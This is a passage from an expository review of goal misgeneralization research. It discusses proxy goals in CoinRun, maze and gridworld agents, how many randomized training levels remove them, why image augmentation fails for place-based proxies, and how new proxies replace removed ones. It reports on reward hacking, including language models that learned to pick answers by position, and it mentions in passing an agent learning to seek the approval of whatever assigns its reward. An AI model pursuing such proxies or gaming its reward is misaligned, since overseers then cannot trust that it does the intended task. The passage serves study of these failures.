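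Newer benchmarks change features of the game that stayed constant during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents on 32 altered versions of 17 Atari games. Many of these versions are simpler than the originals, yet every agent's performance dropped significantly over the full set, which the paper attributes to learned shortcuts. However, a lower score does not show whether an agent lost its competence or used it to pursue a different goal.

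*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) isolates the cause of a failure by changing one visual feature at a time in a platform game. The success rate fell by 99 percent when agents trained against a black background faced purple, lime and indigo ones. It fell by 19 percent for agents trained against red, green and blue backgrounds. But these tests cannot reveal a proxy like the one in CoinRun, because the game rewards the agent for moving right and counts an episode as a success once the agent has gone far enough.

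Nearly constant object positions can cause problems in robotics too. *CaPtain* (2026) examines LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks in which each object's starting position typically varies by only about 1.4 centimetres. Models trained mostly from those starting positions predicted an object's location from the name of the task, and replacing the camera image did not change the predicted coordinates. After the researchers increased the spread to about 15 centimetres, mixed the tasks, and randomized the lighting, camera and materials, the predictions depended on the image again.

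The maze experiments by Brown and Young test goals more directly. Their agents trained in a new maze every episode, but the object they had to reach always had the same colour and shape. The researchers then put pairs of objects into mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to score every object for that agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object it would favour in about 90 percent of held-out pairings. The agents had learned to find their way around the generated mazes, but the training reward had never given them a reason to prefer one of these objects to another.

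## How small a share of randomized levels is enough

Levels where the proxy fails may be hard to think of or take a lot of work to build, so it matters how many an agent needs. In the games where researchers have varied the share of these levels directly, the share needed has ranged from about 1 to about 10 percent of training levels.

### Two percent in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin always in the same place, and across random seeds these agents generally ran past the coin when it was elsewhere. To test how persistent this behavior was, they trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. When they randomized 2 percent of levels, the agents ran past the coin far less often, and larger shares reduced the problem further.

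The researchers' chart plots two kinds of failure. In goal misgeneralization, the agent misses the coin but reaches the end of the level. They measured this on test levels, where the coin's position was always random. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end. They measured this on the training levels, where the coin was usually at the end. Because the two rates come from different levels, adding them does not give a total failure rate.

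An agent that ignores coins still runs into some of them, so the researchers estimated how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. Even the agents trained with the coin in a fixed position misgeneralized less often than such an agent would. Coins may have attracted them a little, but deaths could also explain some of the difference, since an agent that dies before the end of the level does not count as misgeneralizing.

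Shah and colleagues ran a more direct test on their own fixed-coin agents by making the coin invisible. The agents earned almost the same reward as when they could see it, which suggests that they had been hitting coins by accident.

Scores from different teams are hard to compare. Armstrong and colleagues' fixed-coin agent collected 59 percent of randomly placed coins, which they note is quite different from the figure charted in Langosco and colleagues' paper. One of that paper's authors confirmed to them that the two teams had used different baselines.

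Langosco and colleagues describe the effect of randomizing 2 percent of levels as a great improvement, but they don't give a percentage for it in the text. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) had described the experiment earlier in a forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. One commenter on the post read the chart as showing that randomizing 2 percent of levels cut goal misgeneralization to a third of its former rate. The commenter also noticed that capability failures became more common as the researchers randomized more levels, and suggested that perhaps the agents had learned that running right was not enough before they were skilled enough to do anything more complicated.

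More frequent deaths would complicate the result. An agent that dies more often reaches the end less often, so goal misgeneralization can fall even if the agent collects no more coins. Counting the coins collected, along with both kinds of failure, would show how much of the improvement came from a better goal.

The experiment shows only that, with this network, 100,000 levels and 200 million training steps, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of levels removed much of the misgeneralization. About a third of it remained, if the commenter read the chart correctly. The researchers tested no share between zero and 2 percent, so a smaller share might work as well.

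The result may not hold for random coins added in a later training stage. Brown and Young found that reversing the order of two training stages could significantly change an agent's preferences when the two goals shared a feature.

### Moving the goal often, but not far

A designer can also move the coin in most levels but keep it near its usual place. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, they varied the range of positions instead of the share of randomized levels. They drew the coin's horizontal position at random between some starting point and the end of the level, in steps of 10 percent of the level's length, and dropped the coin from above until it landed on something solid. For each range, they trained ten agents, kept the best-scoring version of each, and tested that version for 1,000 episodes.

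Agents trained with coins only in the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. This 20 percent is part of each level's length, so it is not comparable with the 2 percent of levels in the other experiment. If the range includes both endpoints, the coin had three possible positions and was away from the end of the level in about two thirds of training episodes.

By a rough estimate, training with the narrow 20 percent range penalized the proxy more than 30 times as often as training with 2 percent of levels randomized. Armstrong and colleagues' fixed-coin agent missed about 41 percent of randomly placed coins. If any agent running for the end missed displaced coins at that rate, it would fail in about 27 percent of the training levels with the 20 percent range, but in only about 0.8 percent when 2 percent of levels were randomized. The true ratio depends on how easily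 an agent bumps into coins near the end.

Frequent small displacements worked less well in the maze where Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese near the upper right-hand corner. They placed the cheese within a region whose size they varied from 1 to 16, and agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. The researchers were somewhat surprised that agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, because heading for the corner no longer led exactly to the cheese.

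The layouts of the two games may explain the difference. A CoinRun agent starts at the left and has to cross the level, so it comes near the coin wherever the coin is. An agent that learned to run right and grab any coin it sees would do well with coins in the last fifth of the level and also with coins in the middle. In a maze, the route to one corner may not pass near cheese on the other side. A mouse that goes to the corner and then looks around for the cheese will succeed in training but fail when the cheese is far from the corner.

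That habit also reduces the mouse's reward very little in training. The researchers cut the value of a reward by 0.1 percent for every step the mouse took to reach it, a standard way of favouring quick solutions. If visiting the corner first adds 10 steps, the mouse loses only about 1 percent of the reward. Widening the region makes the detour longer, so the mouse loses more by following the proxy. A small region therefore produces many distinguishing levels, but each of them penalizes the proxy only slightly.

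These experiments differed in more than their layouts. Shah and colleagues' network had a memory and trained on nearly 100 million levels, whereas Langosco and colleagues' network had no memory and trained on 100,000. Nobody has trained the same agent on both games with matched ranges, so it is unknown how much each difference contributed.

In a similar maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese in only some of the training levels, and then only within a square region around the corner. Agents trained by ordinary domain randomization did badly when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, whatever the size of the region.

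### Longer episodes in Monster Gridworld

In the game Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues corrected a proxy goal by making episodes longer. The grid is 14 by 14 squares and starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Monsters have a 20 percent chance of moving twice in a turn, so the agent cannot rely on outrunning them, but if a monster collides with a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield are destroyed.

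The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, for at least 3 billion steps in total, and then tested all of them on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. Their behaviour lay between always preferring shields, which was the proxy, and preferring them only when monsters were around.

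Those agents had received enough information to tell the two goals apart, because during training they had earned points for eating some apples and never for shields. But monsters were almost always around, so overvaluing shields barely reduced their scores.

Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, so neither group was still seeking them.

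This is weak evidence about how small a share is enough. Trained agents often destroyed all the monsters after about 25 steps, so up to three quarters of a 100-step episode could have had no monsters. The 100-step agents may therefore have had a lot of experience with situations where shields were useless. The researchers did not train on any length between 25 and 100, where such situations would have been rarer.

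### Three mazes with rare distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested much smaller shares in three maze games they built. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 percent, with 0 and 100 percent for comparison. Each maze was a 13-by-13 grid in which most squares had a 25 percent chance of being a wall, and an episode lasted at most 128 steps. The researchers generated new mazes for every round of training, so the agents could not succeed by memorizing a fixed set.

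Two of the games involve a mouse and cheese. In the third, Keys and Chests, the agent earns a point for each chest it opens, and each one uses up a key. Collecting every key in sight is a good strategy when keys are scarce but wastes time when they are plentiful. In an earlier version of the game, Langosco and colleagues' agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Some tried to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory.

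The last column of the table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels at which domain randomization stopped producing goal misgeneralization.

| Game | Ordinary training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left-hand corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
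| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Agents trained with smaller shares of randomized levels were still skilled. They did well in ordinary levels, and in the distinguishing levels of the two cheese games they were good at reaching the corner or the dish. In Keys and Chests, three keys were enough to open every chest, so the researchers tracked how many the agents carried. The agents carried more keys in the conditions where they earned less reward.

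Given these results, 2 percent is a risky general rule. It would probably have been too little in two of the three games, including the corner maze, even though that game's proxy closely resembles CoinRun's. In both, the proxy is a fixed place where the reward always used to be.

The corner agents also had plenty of examples to learn from. They trained for 200 million steps, or at least 1.5 million episodes. At a share of 1 percent, at least 15,000 of those episodes would have had randomly placed cheese, and the agents still misgeneralized.

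How much reward each proxy loses may explain part of the pattern. In Cheese on a Dish, reaching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes there first gets no cheese. In Keys and Chests, an agent that collects unnecessary keys can still open all the chests, only later. These mazes use the same discount of 0.1 percent per step, so a 20-step detour reduces the value of the chests that follow by about 2 percent. The loss is larger if the agent runs out of time.

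This explanation does not work for the corner maze. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there also gets no cheese, yet the agents needed about ten times as many distinguishing levels as in the dish game. One possible reason is that a fixed corner is easier to learn, since the mouse can find it without looking for any object. A mouse that heads for the dish already has to locate something that moves from maze to maze, so switching to the cheese might be a smaller change. The researchers did not test this.

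To find where in the corner maze the agents failed, the researchers placed one trained agent from each condition in a single maze, always at the same starting point, with the cheese in each of 122 squares in turn. As the share of distinguishing levels rose, agents reached the cheese in more of these positions. Some agents failed to collect the cheese in certain squares although they could collect it elsewhere. A good average score can therefore hide places where the agent still ignores the goal.

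Training only on distinguishing levels can also hurt performance on ordinary ones. In Keys and Chests, agents that trained only on mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests did worse in ordinary mazes because they had never had to manage with few keys.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used minimax regret training as an alternative to plain randomization. This method concentrates on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the corner maze, it prevented misgeneralization when only 1 percent of the levels in the underlying distribution were distinguishing levels.

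### The share and the length of training

An agent may head for the corner for a while even when the cheese is usually somewhere else. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, removed the inner walls from the corner maze, leaving an open area of 11 by 11 squares. In one experiment, they put the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. The agent still passed through two simpler strategies before it learned to go straight to the cheese.

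At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it still headed for the top left, but chose a route through the cheese if there was one. Finally, it went directly to the cheese. Between these stages its performance hardly changed for long periods and then improved suddenly.

The middle strategy can look like partial success. The grid allows 14,520 combinations of starting square and cheese square, and in 4,235 of them (29 percent) the mouse can reach the cheese by moving only up and left. An agent could therefore adjust its route to collect nearly a third of randomly placed cheese without ever moving right or down to reach it.

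The researchers explain the stages as a trade-off between performance and simplicity. They measure performance by regret, the gap between an agent's return and the best possible return. For simplicity they use a quantity called the local learning coefficient, which is lower when a larger region of the network's possible weights produces nearly the same performance. In their theory, an idealized learner prefers a simple strategy with more regret until it has seen enough episodes, and then switches to a more complex strategy with less. The switch comes after about n episodes, where

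n / log n = (extra complexity of the better strategy) / (extra regret of the simpler one).

This formula connects the randomized share to the length of training. When the cheese is in the corner, going to the corner and going to the cheese are equally good, so the corner strategy has extra regret only in the randomized levels. If the designer randomizes a tenth as many levels, the extra regret falls to a tenth, and n / log n at the switch becomes ten times as large. A learner that would have switched after 1 million episodes would instead switch after about 12 million.

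Elliott and colleagues proved their result for an idealized form of Bayesian learning, and they regard its exact relationship to ordinary training as an open problem. Their experiments with ordinary training confirmed the qualitative prediction that agents move in stages from simple strategies to more complex ones that perform better. The calculation of 12 million episodes therefore only illustrates how the share might matter.

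The idealized theory fits one result from the dish maze, where agents trained with 0.1 percent randomized levels gave up the proxy only after 200 million steps. If the theory applied there, a share of 0.01 percent would require more than 2 billion steps, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues stopped training at 1.5 billion.

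## Changing appearances versus changing where the goal lies

All the experiments on the randomized share changed the game itself, for instance by moving the cheese or altering the number of keys, which requires a generator or simulator that the designer can edit. Editing only the images the agent receives is much easier. Around 2020, researchers found several ways to do this that made agents better at unfamiliar levels. These methods can break some proxies, but not the one in CoinRun.

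### Editing the picture and editing the situation

Let s be the state, the full situation in the game, and let x be the picture the agent sees. Observation augmentation applies a transformation t to the picture, such as a crop, a colour change or added noise, and trains the policy to act the same way on x and t(x). The state and the reward stay the same. Structural randomization changes s, which produces a new picture and often a new best action. In CoinRun, recolouring the sky is augmentation, while moving the coin to the middle of the level is structural randomization.

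According to *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020), a policy should choose each action with the same probability, and have the same expected return from that point on, for an observation x and its transformed version t(x). A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but mirroring a game picture swaps left and right, so the action that earned reward in the original may be wrong in the mirrored version.

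Cropping, recolouring or adding noise to an ordinary CoinRun image does not move the coin away from the wall at the right-hand end, and the reward still comes from reaching that spot. A policy that always moves right already acts the same on an image x and its augmented version t(x), so augmentation does not correct it. The share of distinguishing levels stays at zero however many augmented images the agent sees.

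Some image edits might even favour the proxy. Cutout, for example, covers a random patch of the picture. If the patch hides the coin, training pushes the policy to act as though the coin were still visible, which is easy for an agent that just runs right. Mirroring the picture and swapping the left and right actions would stop "go right" from working, but the agent could still head for the wall, because the wall and the coin change sides together.

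A designer could also cut the coin out of the picture and paste it somewhere else. But the real coin would still be at the end of the level, so an agent that went to the pasted coin would earn nothing, and training would teach it to ignore the coins it sees.

Augmentation could still influence which goal the agent learns by changing which features are easy to learn. For example, if an edit scrambled the walls but left the coins sharp, the network might learn to rely on the coins. However, the reward would not favour that outcome, so the designer would be depending on the network's inductive bias.

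The same kind of proxy can occur in text. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained language models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A, and the models learned to choose by position. Shuffling the options would have varied the position of the correct answer, but rewording the questions would not have.

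Structural randomization is not always possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train in the distinguishing levels they identify, perhaps in a simulator or a learned model of the world. They write that other assumptions may be needed if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing.

### Random layers, crops and penalties

The main augmentation methods date from 2019 and 2020. In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) placed a layer with random weights between the image and the agent's network. They redrew the weights at every training iteration, so the same scene appeared in new colours and textures. They used the original image about a tenth of the time, because training only on randomized images can be difficult. They also penalized the network when its internal features for a randomized image differed from those for the original.

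In the first experiment, agents trained on a single CoinRun level and then played it with only the background changed. An ordinary agent's success rate fell from 100 percent to 34.6 percent. Randomly changing brightness, contrast and saturation during training, the best of the simpler edits tested, raised success on the changed level to 43.1 percent, and the random layer raised it to 78.1 percent. In a larger experiment, agents trained on 500 levels that used half of the game's visual themes and then played 1,000 levels that used the other half. Their success rate on the new levels was 39.8 percent with cutout and 58.7 percent with the random layer.

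These agents had become much better at coping with unfamiliar scenery, but the coin was always at the far right, so it was impossible to tell from their scores whether they were pursuing the coin or just heading right.

*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee et al., 2020) compared ten simple edits, including crops, rotations, cutout and colour changes. The edits varied across training examples but stayed the same across consecutive frames, so the agent could still judge how fast things were moving. For agents trained on 200 levels of the Procgen game BigFish, random crops raised the average score on new levels from 4.3 to 6.7. Agents trained with crops on only 100 levels scored 5.4, still higher than agents trained on 200 levels without augmentation.

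In Jumper, where the agent has to navigate unfamiliar maps, none of the edits improved the score with 200 training levels. Laskin and colleagues attribute the weak results in this game to its varied map layouts, which require the agent to generalize to new structures as well as new appearances.

Feeding edited pictures directly into training can also distort the learning algorithm. The usual algorithm for these games compares how probable an action is under the updated policy with how probable it was when the agent took it. If one probability comes from the edited picture and the other from the original, they can differ even before the policy has changed. Raileanu and colleagues therefore calculated this comparison from the original pictures alone and used the edited ones only for two penalties:

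J = J₀ − α(G_π + G_V)

Here J₀ is the algorithm's ordinary objective, and α sets the strength of the penalties. G_π measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ between x and t(x), and G_V is the squared difference between the estimates of future return for x and t(x).

During training, an automatic rule tried eight kinds of edit and increasingly chose those followed by high returns. Across the 16 Procgen games, the method improved scores by 19 percent on training levels and 40 percent on new ones. Crops worked best in half the games, while colour changes worked best in some others, including Ninja.

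An agent trained with one kind of image edit may still perform poorly when the image changes in another way. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) compared random layers with overlaid images. Which worked better depended on whether the test changed the colours or put a video in the background, and combining the two edits reduced this dependence.

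### Observational overfitting

Augmentation is more useful when the false cue is part of the picture's appearance. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving forward. They mapped which parts of the picture influenced the agents' decisions. The maps highlighted the score and timer display in the corner, which has no effect on the game but changes as the agent progresses.

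An agent that could see only this display reached the same training reward as one that saw the whole screen. When the researchers covered the display with a black rectangle during training, scores on 11 new levels rose by about 10 percent, from 1,052 to 1,141 points for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which slide backwards as the character moves forward.

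Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting, meaning that an agent relies on properties of the picture that are irrelevant to how the game works. They write the picture as

x = h(f(s), g_θ(s)),

where f(s) contains the features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the character and the monsters, and g_θ(s) contains features such as the scenery, which depend on the level's parameter θ. The function h combines them into one picture. Since both parts depend on the state s, the scenery can predict progress in the training levels. In a new level θ is different, and the prediction may fail.

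Recolouring or covering the scenery changes g_θ(s) but not f(s), so an agent that relies on the scenery loses its cue. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (2020) describes this as a simulated intervention, useful when researchers cannot change the real cause. Designers need prior knowledge to choose the edits well, because the edits should affect only features that the prediction target does not cause. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) proves that edits which don't change the outcome produce the same data as a soft intervention, which alters how a variable is generated without fixing its value.

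Lee and colleagues tested a proxy of this kind in image classification. They trained networks on pictures of bright dogs and dark cats, then tested them on dark dogs and bright cats. An ordinary network classified only 40.3 percent of the test pictures correctly, which is worse than guessing and suggests it was often judging by brightness. Turning the training pictures grey raised accuracy to 70.9 percent, and the random layer raised it to 84.4 percent.

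### A robot that performs the wrong task

Most tests of augmentation measure only performance. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) also measured how often a robot competently did something other than what it was told. The researchers trained a robot arm's control model on demonstrations from two camera positions. The instruction was always to handle one object in demonstrations from the first position, and another object in those from the second. They then swapped the pairings. When the robot saw the scene from the first position and was told to handle the second object, it tended to handle the first object instead.

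One attempted remedy used an image generator to show each demonstration from the other camera's position. The other added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions. In the table, a wrong-task score of 0 means the robot no longer did the task associated with the camera position.

| Training data | Wrong-task score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
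| With generated views | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| With a third object seen from both positions | 0 | 0.75 |

Augmentation worked here because the proxy was the camera position, which doesn't affect which object the robot should handle. Adding a third object worked even better, although the new demonstrations never showed the first two objects from the swapped positions. Each camera position now went with two tasks, so the robot had to use the instruction to tell them apart. The comparison isn't entirely even, because adding the third object also meant adding new demonstrations. The researchers also acknowledge that their real-world tests were small.

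The two measures do not always improve together. In simulation, the models stopped doing the wrong task before they learned to do the right one, so a lower wrong-task score may just mean that the robot now fails in a different way.

Xing and colleagues also swapped objects between the training pictures, which lowered the wrong-task score on a real robot from 0.8 to about 0.25. This resembles pasting the coin elsewhere in CoinRun, except that the robot learned from demonstrations instead of reward. The recorded arm movement can still be correct for the new instruction if the new object takes the old one's place.

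More varied views did not always help. When the researchers increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position, one model's success rate in unfamiliar pairings fell to zero. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) addresses the same fault by changing what the robot's model learns to represent, training it to predict how the scene will develop while suppressing irrelevant visual features.

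### Edits that erase the goal

Augmentation can also remove information the agent needs. In BigFish, Laskin and colleagues found that passing the picture through a random layer cut the score from 4.3 to 1.2, and random colour changes cut it to 1.5. *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids colour changes in Procgen games where object colours carry meaning. It also avoids random crops in games whose picture is centred on the agent, because cropping can make the agent hard to find.

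In the platform game built by Cherepanov and colleagues, agents trained with random cropping and resizing failed to learn. The researchers think these changes disturbed the screen positions that an agent needs to judge its distance from a cliff or time a jump. Covering patches of the picture with random colours improved results in seven of the eight hardest tests, but large gaps between training and test performance remained.

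Lee and colleagues warn that their random layer would fail if an agent had to collect some objects and avoid others that differed only in colour. They tried a version of CoinRun with good gold coins and bad silver ones, and the agent did well even when the background changed. But the map was always the same, and they explain that the agent could use the coins' locations. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the agent learned to prefer gold. If the gold and silver coins had traded places, it might have collected the silver ones.

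Not every task that involves colour is at risk. If a key opens a door of the same colour, the random layer changes both in the same way, and the agent can still match them.

Choosing an augmentation means deciding what the agent should ignore. In the maze where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, recolouring the line would help teach the agent to seek lines, but it would erase the goal if the designers wanted the agent to seek yellow things. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) notes that robotics researchers often rely on ad hoc rules to balance visual variety against the loss of information.

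To correct an agent's habit of collecting every key before opening the last chest, the designer has to change the numbers of keys and chests. Changing only appearances would not be enough. The table matches each of four types of proxy with the variation that can separate it from the intended goal.

| Proxy | Example | Variation that can break it | Can picture edits provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
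| Background texture | Clouds that move as Sonic advances | Change or cover the background independently of progress | Yes |
| Object colour | Yellow, when the goal is a line | Recolour the object independently of its shape | Yes, unless colour defines the goal |
| Place | The right-hand end in CoinRun | Move the coin independently of the wall | No, if the agent learns from reward |
| Order of events | Collecting all the keys before opening the last chest | Vary the numbers of keys and chests | No |

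## How a new proxy replaces one that was removed

Several features of an environment can predict reward at the same time. If designers vary only one of them, an agent can keep earning full reward by relying on another. Proxy substitution occurs when an agent learns a second proxy after variation has stopped the first from predicting reward.

### Three cues for one goal

Suppose designers want an agent to find lines in a maze. In training, the target is always a yellow line in the top right-hand corner, so the agent can find it by its position, colour or shape. If the generator instead places the line at random, going to the corner rarely earns reward, but going to yellow things still earns full reward. If the generator also randomizes the line's colour, seeking yellow stops working, and shape is the only one of the three cues that still does.

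The designers wanted the agent to go by shape, but it might still not learn to. If the line is the only object in the maze, the agent can learn to head for anything that isn't wall or floor. To rule that out, the designers have to add other objects that earn no reward. Even then, the agent could learn to seek the approval of whatever assigns the reward.

Once the line's position varies, seeking either its colour or its shape earns the same reward, so the agent tends to learn whichever is easier. A network can detect colour from a single pixel, but shape depends on how several pixels are arranged. An agent that seeks yellow soon succeeds almost every time, so learning about lines would add little reward. Brown and Young compare a similar effect in their maze agents to gradient starvation, in which the features a network already relies on suppress the learning of others.

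The easiest cue depends on the particular colours and shapes. In Brown and Young's model, an agent that starts without preferences and trains on one object also comes to value objects that resemble it. The value of a new object, as a fraction of the training object's value, is

φ′ · K · φ / (φ · K · φ),

where φ lists the features of the training object, φ′ lists those of the new one, and K is a table of similarities between features, fitted to the agents' choices. With the published table, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 63 percent of the red cross's value and a red diamond 29 percent, so shape wins. Training on a blue diamond gives the blue cross 47 percent and the red diamond 41 percent, so colour narrowly wins. The model favours the blue cross both times, first for its shape and then for its colour.

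### The yellow-line maze

In the yellow-line maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the line at random during training, so its position was no longer a useful cue. Their agents chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89 percent of 102 episodes, which exclude those where the agent could reach the gem only by passing through the red line. In an earlier version by jbkjr and Langosco, an agent trained on a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

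These results show which cue agents used when position was uninformative, but not that randomizing position made them switch, because the agents that learned to go to a corner had trained on cheese, not on a yellow line. A direct test would use the same object throughout and measure how strongly agents prefer its colour, first when its position is fixed and then when it is random.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with the original test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the red line disappear about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. An agent may therefore have gone to the gem because it could not see the line.

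The researchers built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, and cut the training time for one agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes. In the first experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most of these agents still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem.

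Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace much of this to the way computers store colour. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line from its red values, its green values or both. An agent that uses only green values can't see a red line against a black background, but it can see a yellow gem. An apparent preference for yellow over lines can thus come from an arbitrary choice between red and green values.

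To check this, they trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that favoured the green line also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, but this relationship explained only 56 percent of the variation. In another test, they trained 100 agents on a red line, which was visible only in the red values. These agents also split about evenly when offered a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

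A small number of training runs can also miss unusual agents. Researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of them was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

The substitute proxy in this study is harder to anticipate. Designers who listed place, colour and shape as possible proxies would probably not have listed "bright in the green channel", and they might have recoloured the line without changing its green value.

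One commenter on jbkjr and Langosco's post suggested adding objects of the same colour but different shapes to make the agent learn shape. Brown and Young's model supports the idea. Let g and d be the directions in which the features of the goal and of another object, called a distractor, push the agent's preferences. Each training update is proportional to

(1 − P_g) · g − P_d · d,

where P_g and P_d are the probabilities that the agent chooses the goal and the distractor. If it always chooses one or the other, 1 − P_g equals P_d, and the update is proportional to g − d. A colour that both objects share then cancels out, so training acts on the difference in shape.

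### Two proxies in CoinRun, and a useful means

A single agent can also contain more than one proxy. Langosco and colleagues used an actor-critic method, which trains a network to produce two outputs: an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. Training reinforces actions that turn out better than the critic estimated.

The researchers compared the critic's value estimates for 950 CoinRun pictures from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the test with the permeable end wall, the estimate in a typical episode peaked just before the agent reached the wall, because the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall. The actor had learned to move right, so it always ran on through.

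Moving the coin away from the end would make both proxies earn less reward. Moving only the wall would not, because the actor could still earn reward by running right. The difference between the actor's and critic's proxies also suggests that a substitute may already be present in the network when designers remove the first proxy, although this experiment did not test whether the critic's proxy could take over the agent's behaviour.

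In Keys and Chests, the proxy was collecting keys, which was a useful step towards the goal. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key led to a reward. The agents kept collecting keys in test levels where half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because an agent comes across them more often than it earns rewards. The commenter on the earlier post proposed a slightly different description, "collect all the keys and then open all the chests".

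The positions of the keys and chests already varied between levels, so designers who randomized these positions to prevent a location proxy could still have ended up with an agent that collected too many keys.

### The Whac-A-Mole effect in image classifiers

Researchers have studied a similar problem more systematically in image classification. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built UrbanCars, a set of pictures in which a network has to tell city cars from country cars. Each picture has a background, such as an alley or a forest road, and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training pictures, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95 percent of the time.

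The table shows how far accuracy dropped, in percentage points, when one or both cues did not match the car. The first row shows ordinary training. The other rows show a method that gives more weight to the groups of pictures on which the network does worst. This method needs labels to form the groups.

| Labelled cues | Mismatched background | Mismatched object | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
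| None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for one cue made the network more vulnerable to the other. The same thing happened with all four label-based methods that Li and colleagues tested, whichever cue they labelled. However, accuracy improved in every case when both cues were mismatched.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains both results with a simple linear model. Each cue has a strength, and so does the feature that really matters, which here is the car's body. The network classifies a picture correctly if

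body + (cues that match the car) − (cues that don't) > 0.

Randomizing a cue removes it from this sum. Suppose the body has strength 2, the background 3 and the object 4. A picture with a misleading object and a matching background scores 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, so the network classifies it correctly. If designers randomize the background in training, the score falls to 2 − 4 = −2 and the network gets it wrong. But in the worst case, when the object and background both mislead, randomizing the background raises the score from −5 to −2.

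The object's strength stays at 4 throughout this example, so the network does worse because the background no longer offsets the misleading object, not because it has learned to rely on the object more. A Whac-A-Mole result in the scores is therefore not enough to show proxy substitution. Showing substitution requires measuring how strongly the network relies on the second cue before and after designers vary the first.

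Alavi also trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight misleading cues. Randomizing four of the cues made accuracy fall by about 42 percentage points on pictures where only the other four misled. Before any cue was randomized, the cues were so redundant that changing one rarely changed the network's answer. A test that checked only for changed answers found no cues in three of five runs, but measuring the network's confidence revealed all eight. For the same reason, changing one feature at a time could miss a proxy in a game agent. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) similarly warns that a model that passes tests for known shortcuts may have moved to unknown ones instead of using relevant features.

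The general mechanism also applies to reinforcement learning, because following a cue that still predicts reward keeps bringing reward whatever happens to the other cues. Li and colleagues' numbers don't carry over, because their classifiers learned from a fixed set of pictures in which each cue was wrong 5 percent of the time, while the coin in CoinRun is always at the end of the level. An agent also produces its own training experience, and may stop encountering evidence against a proxy once it has formed a habit. Finally, a classifier can combine several weak cues into one answer, but an agent often has to choose which of two places to go to.

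### Policies that recognize randomized levels

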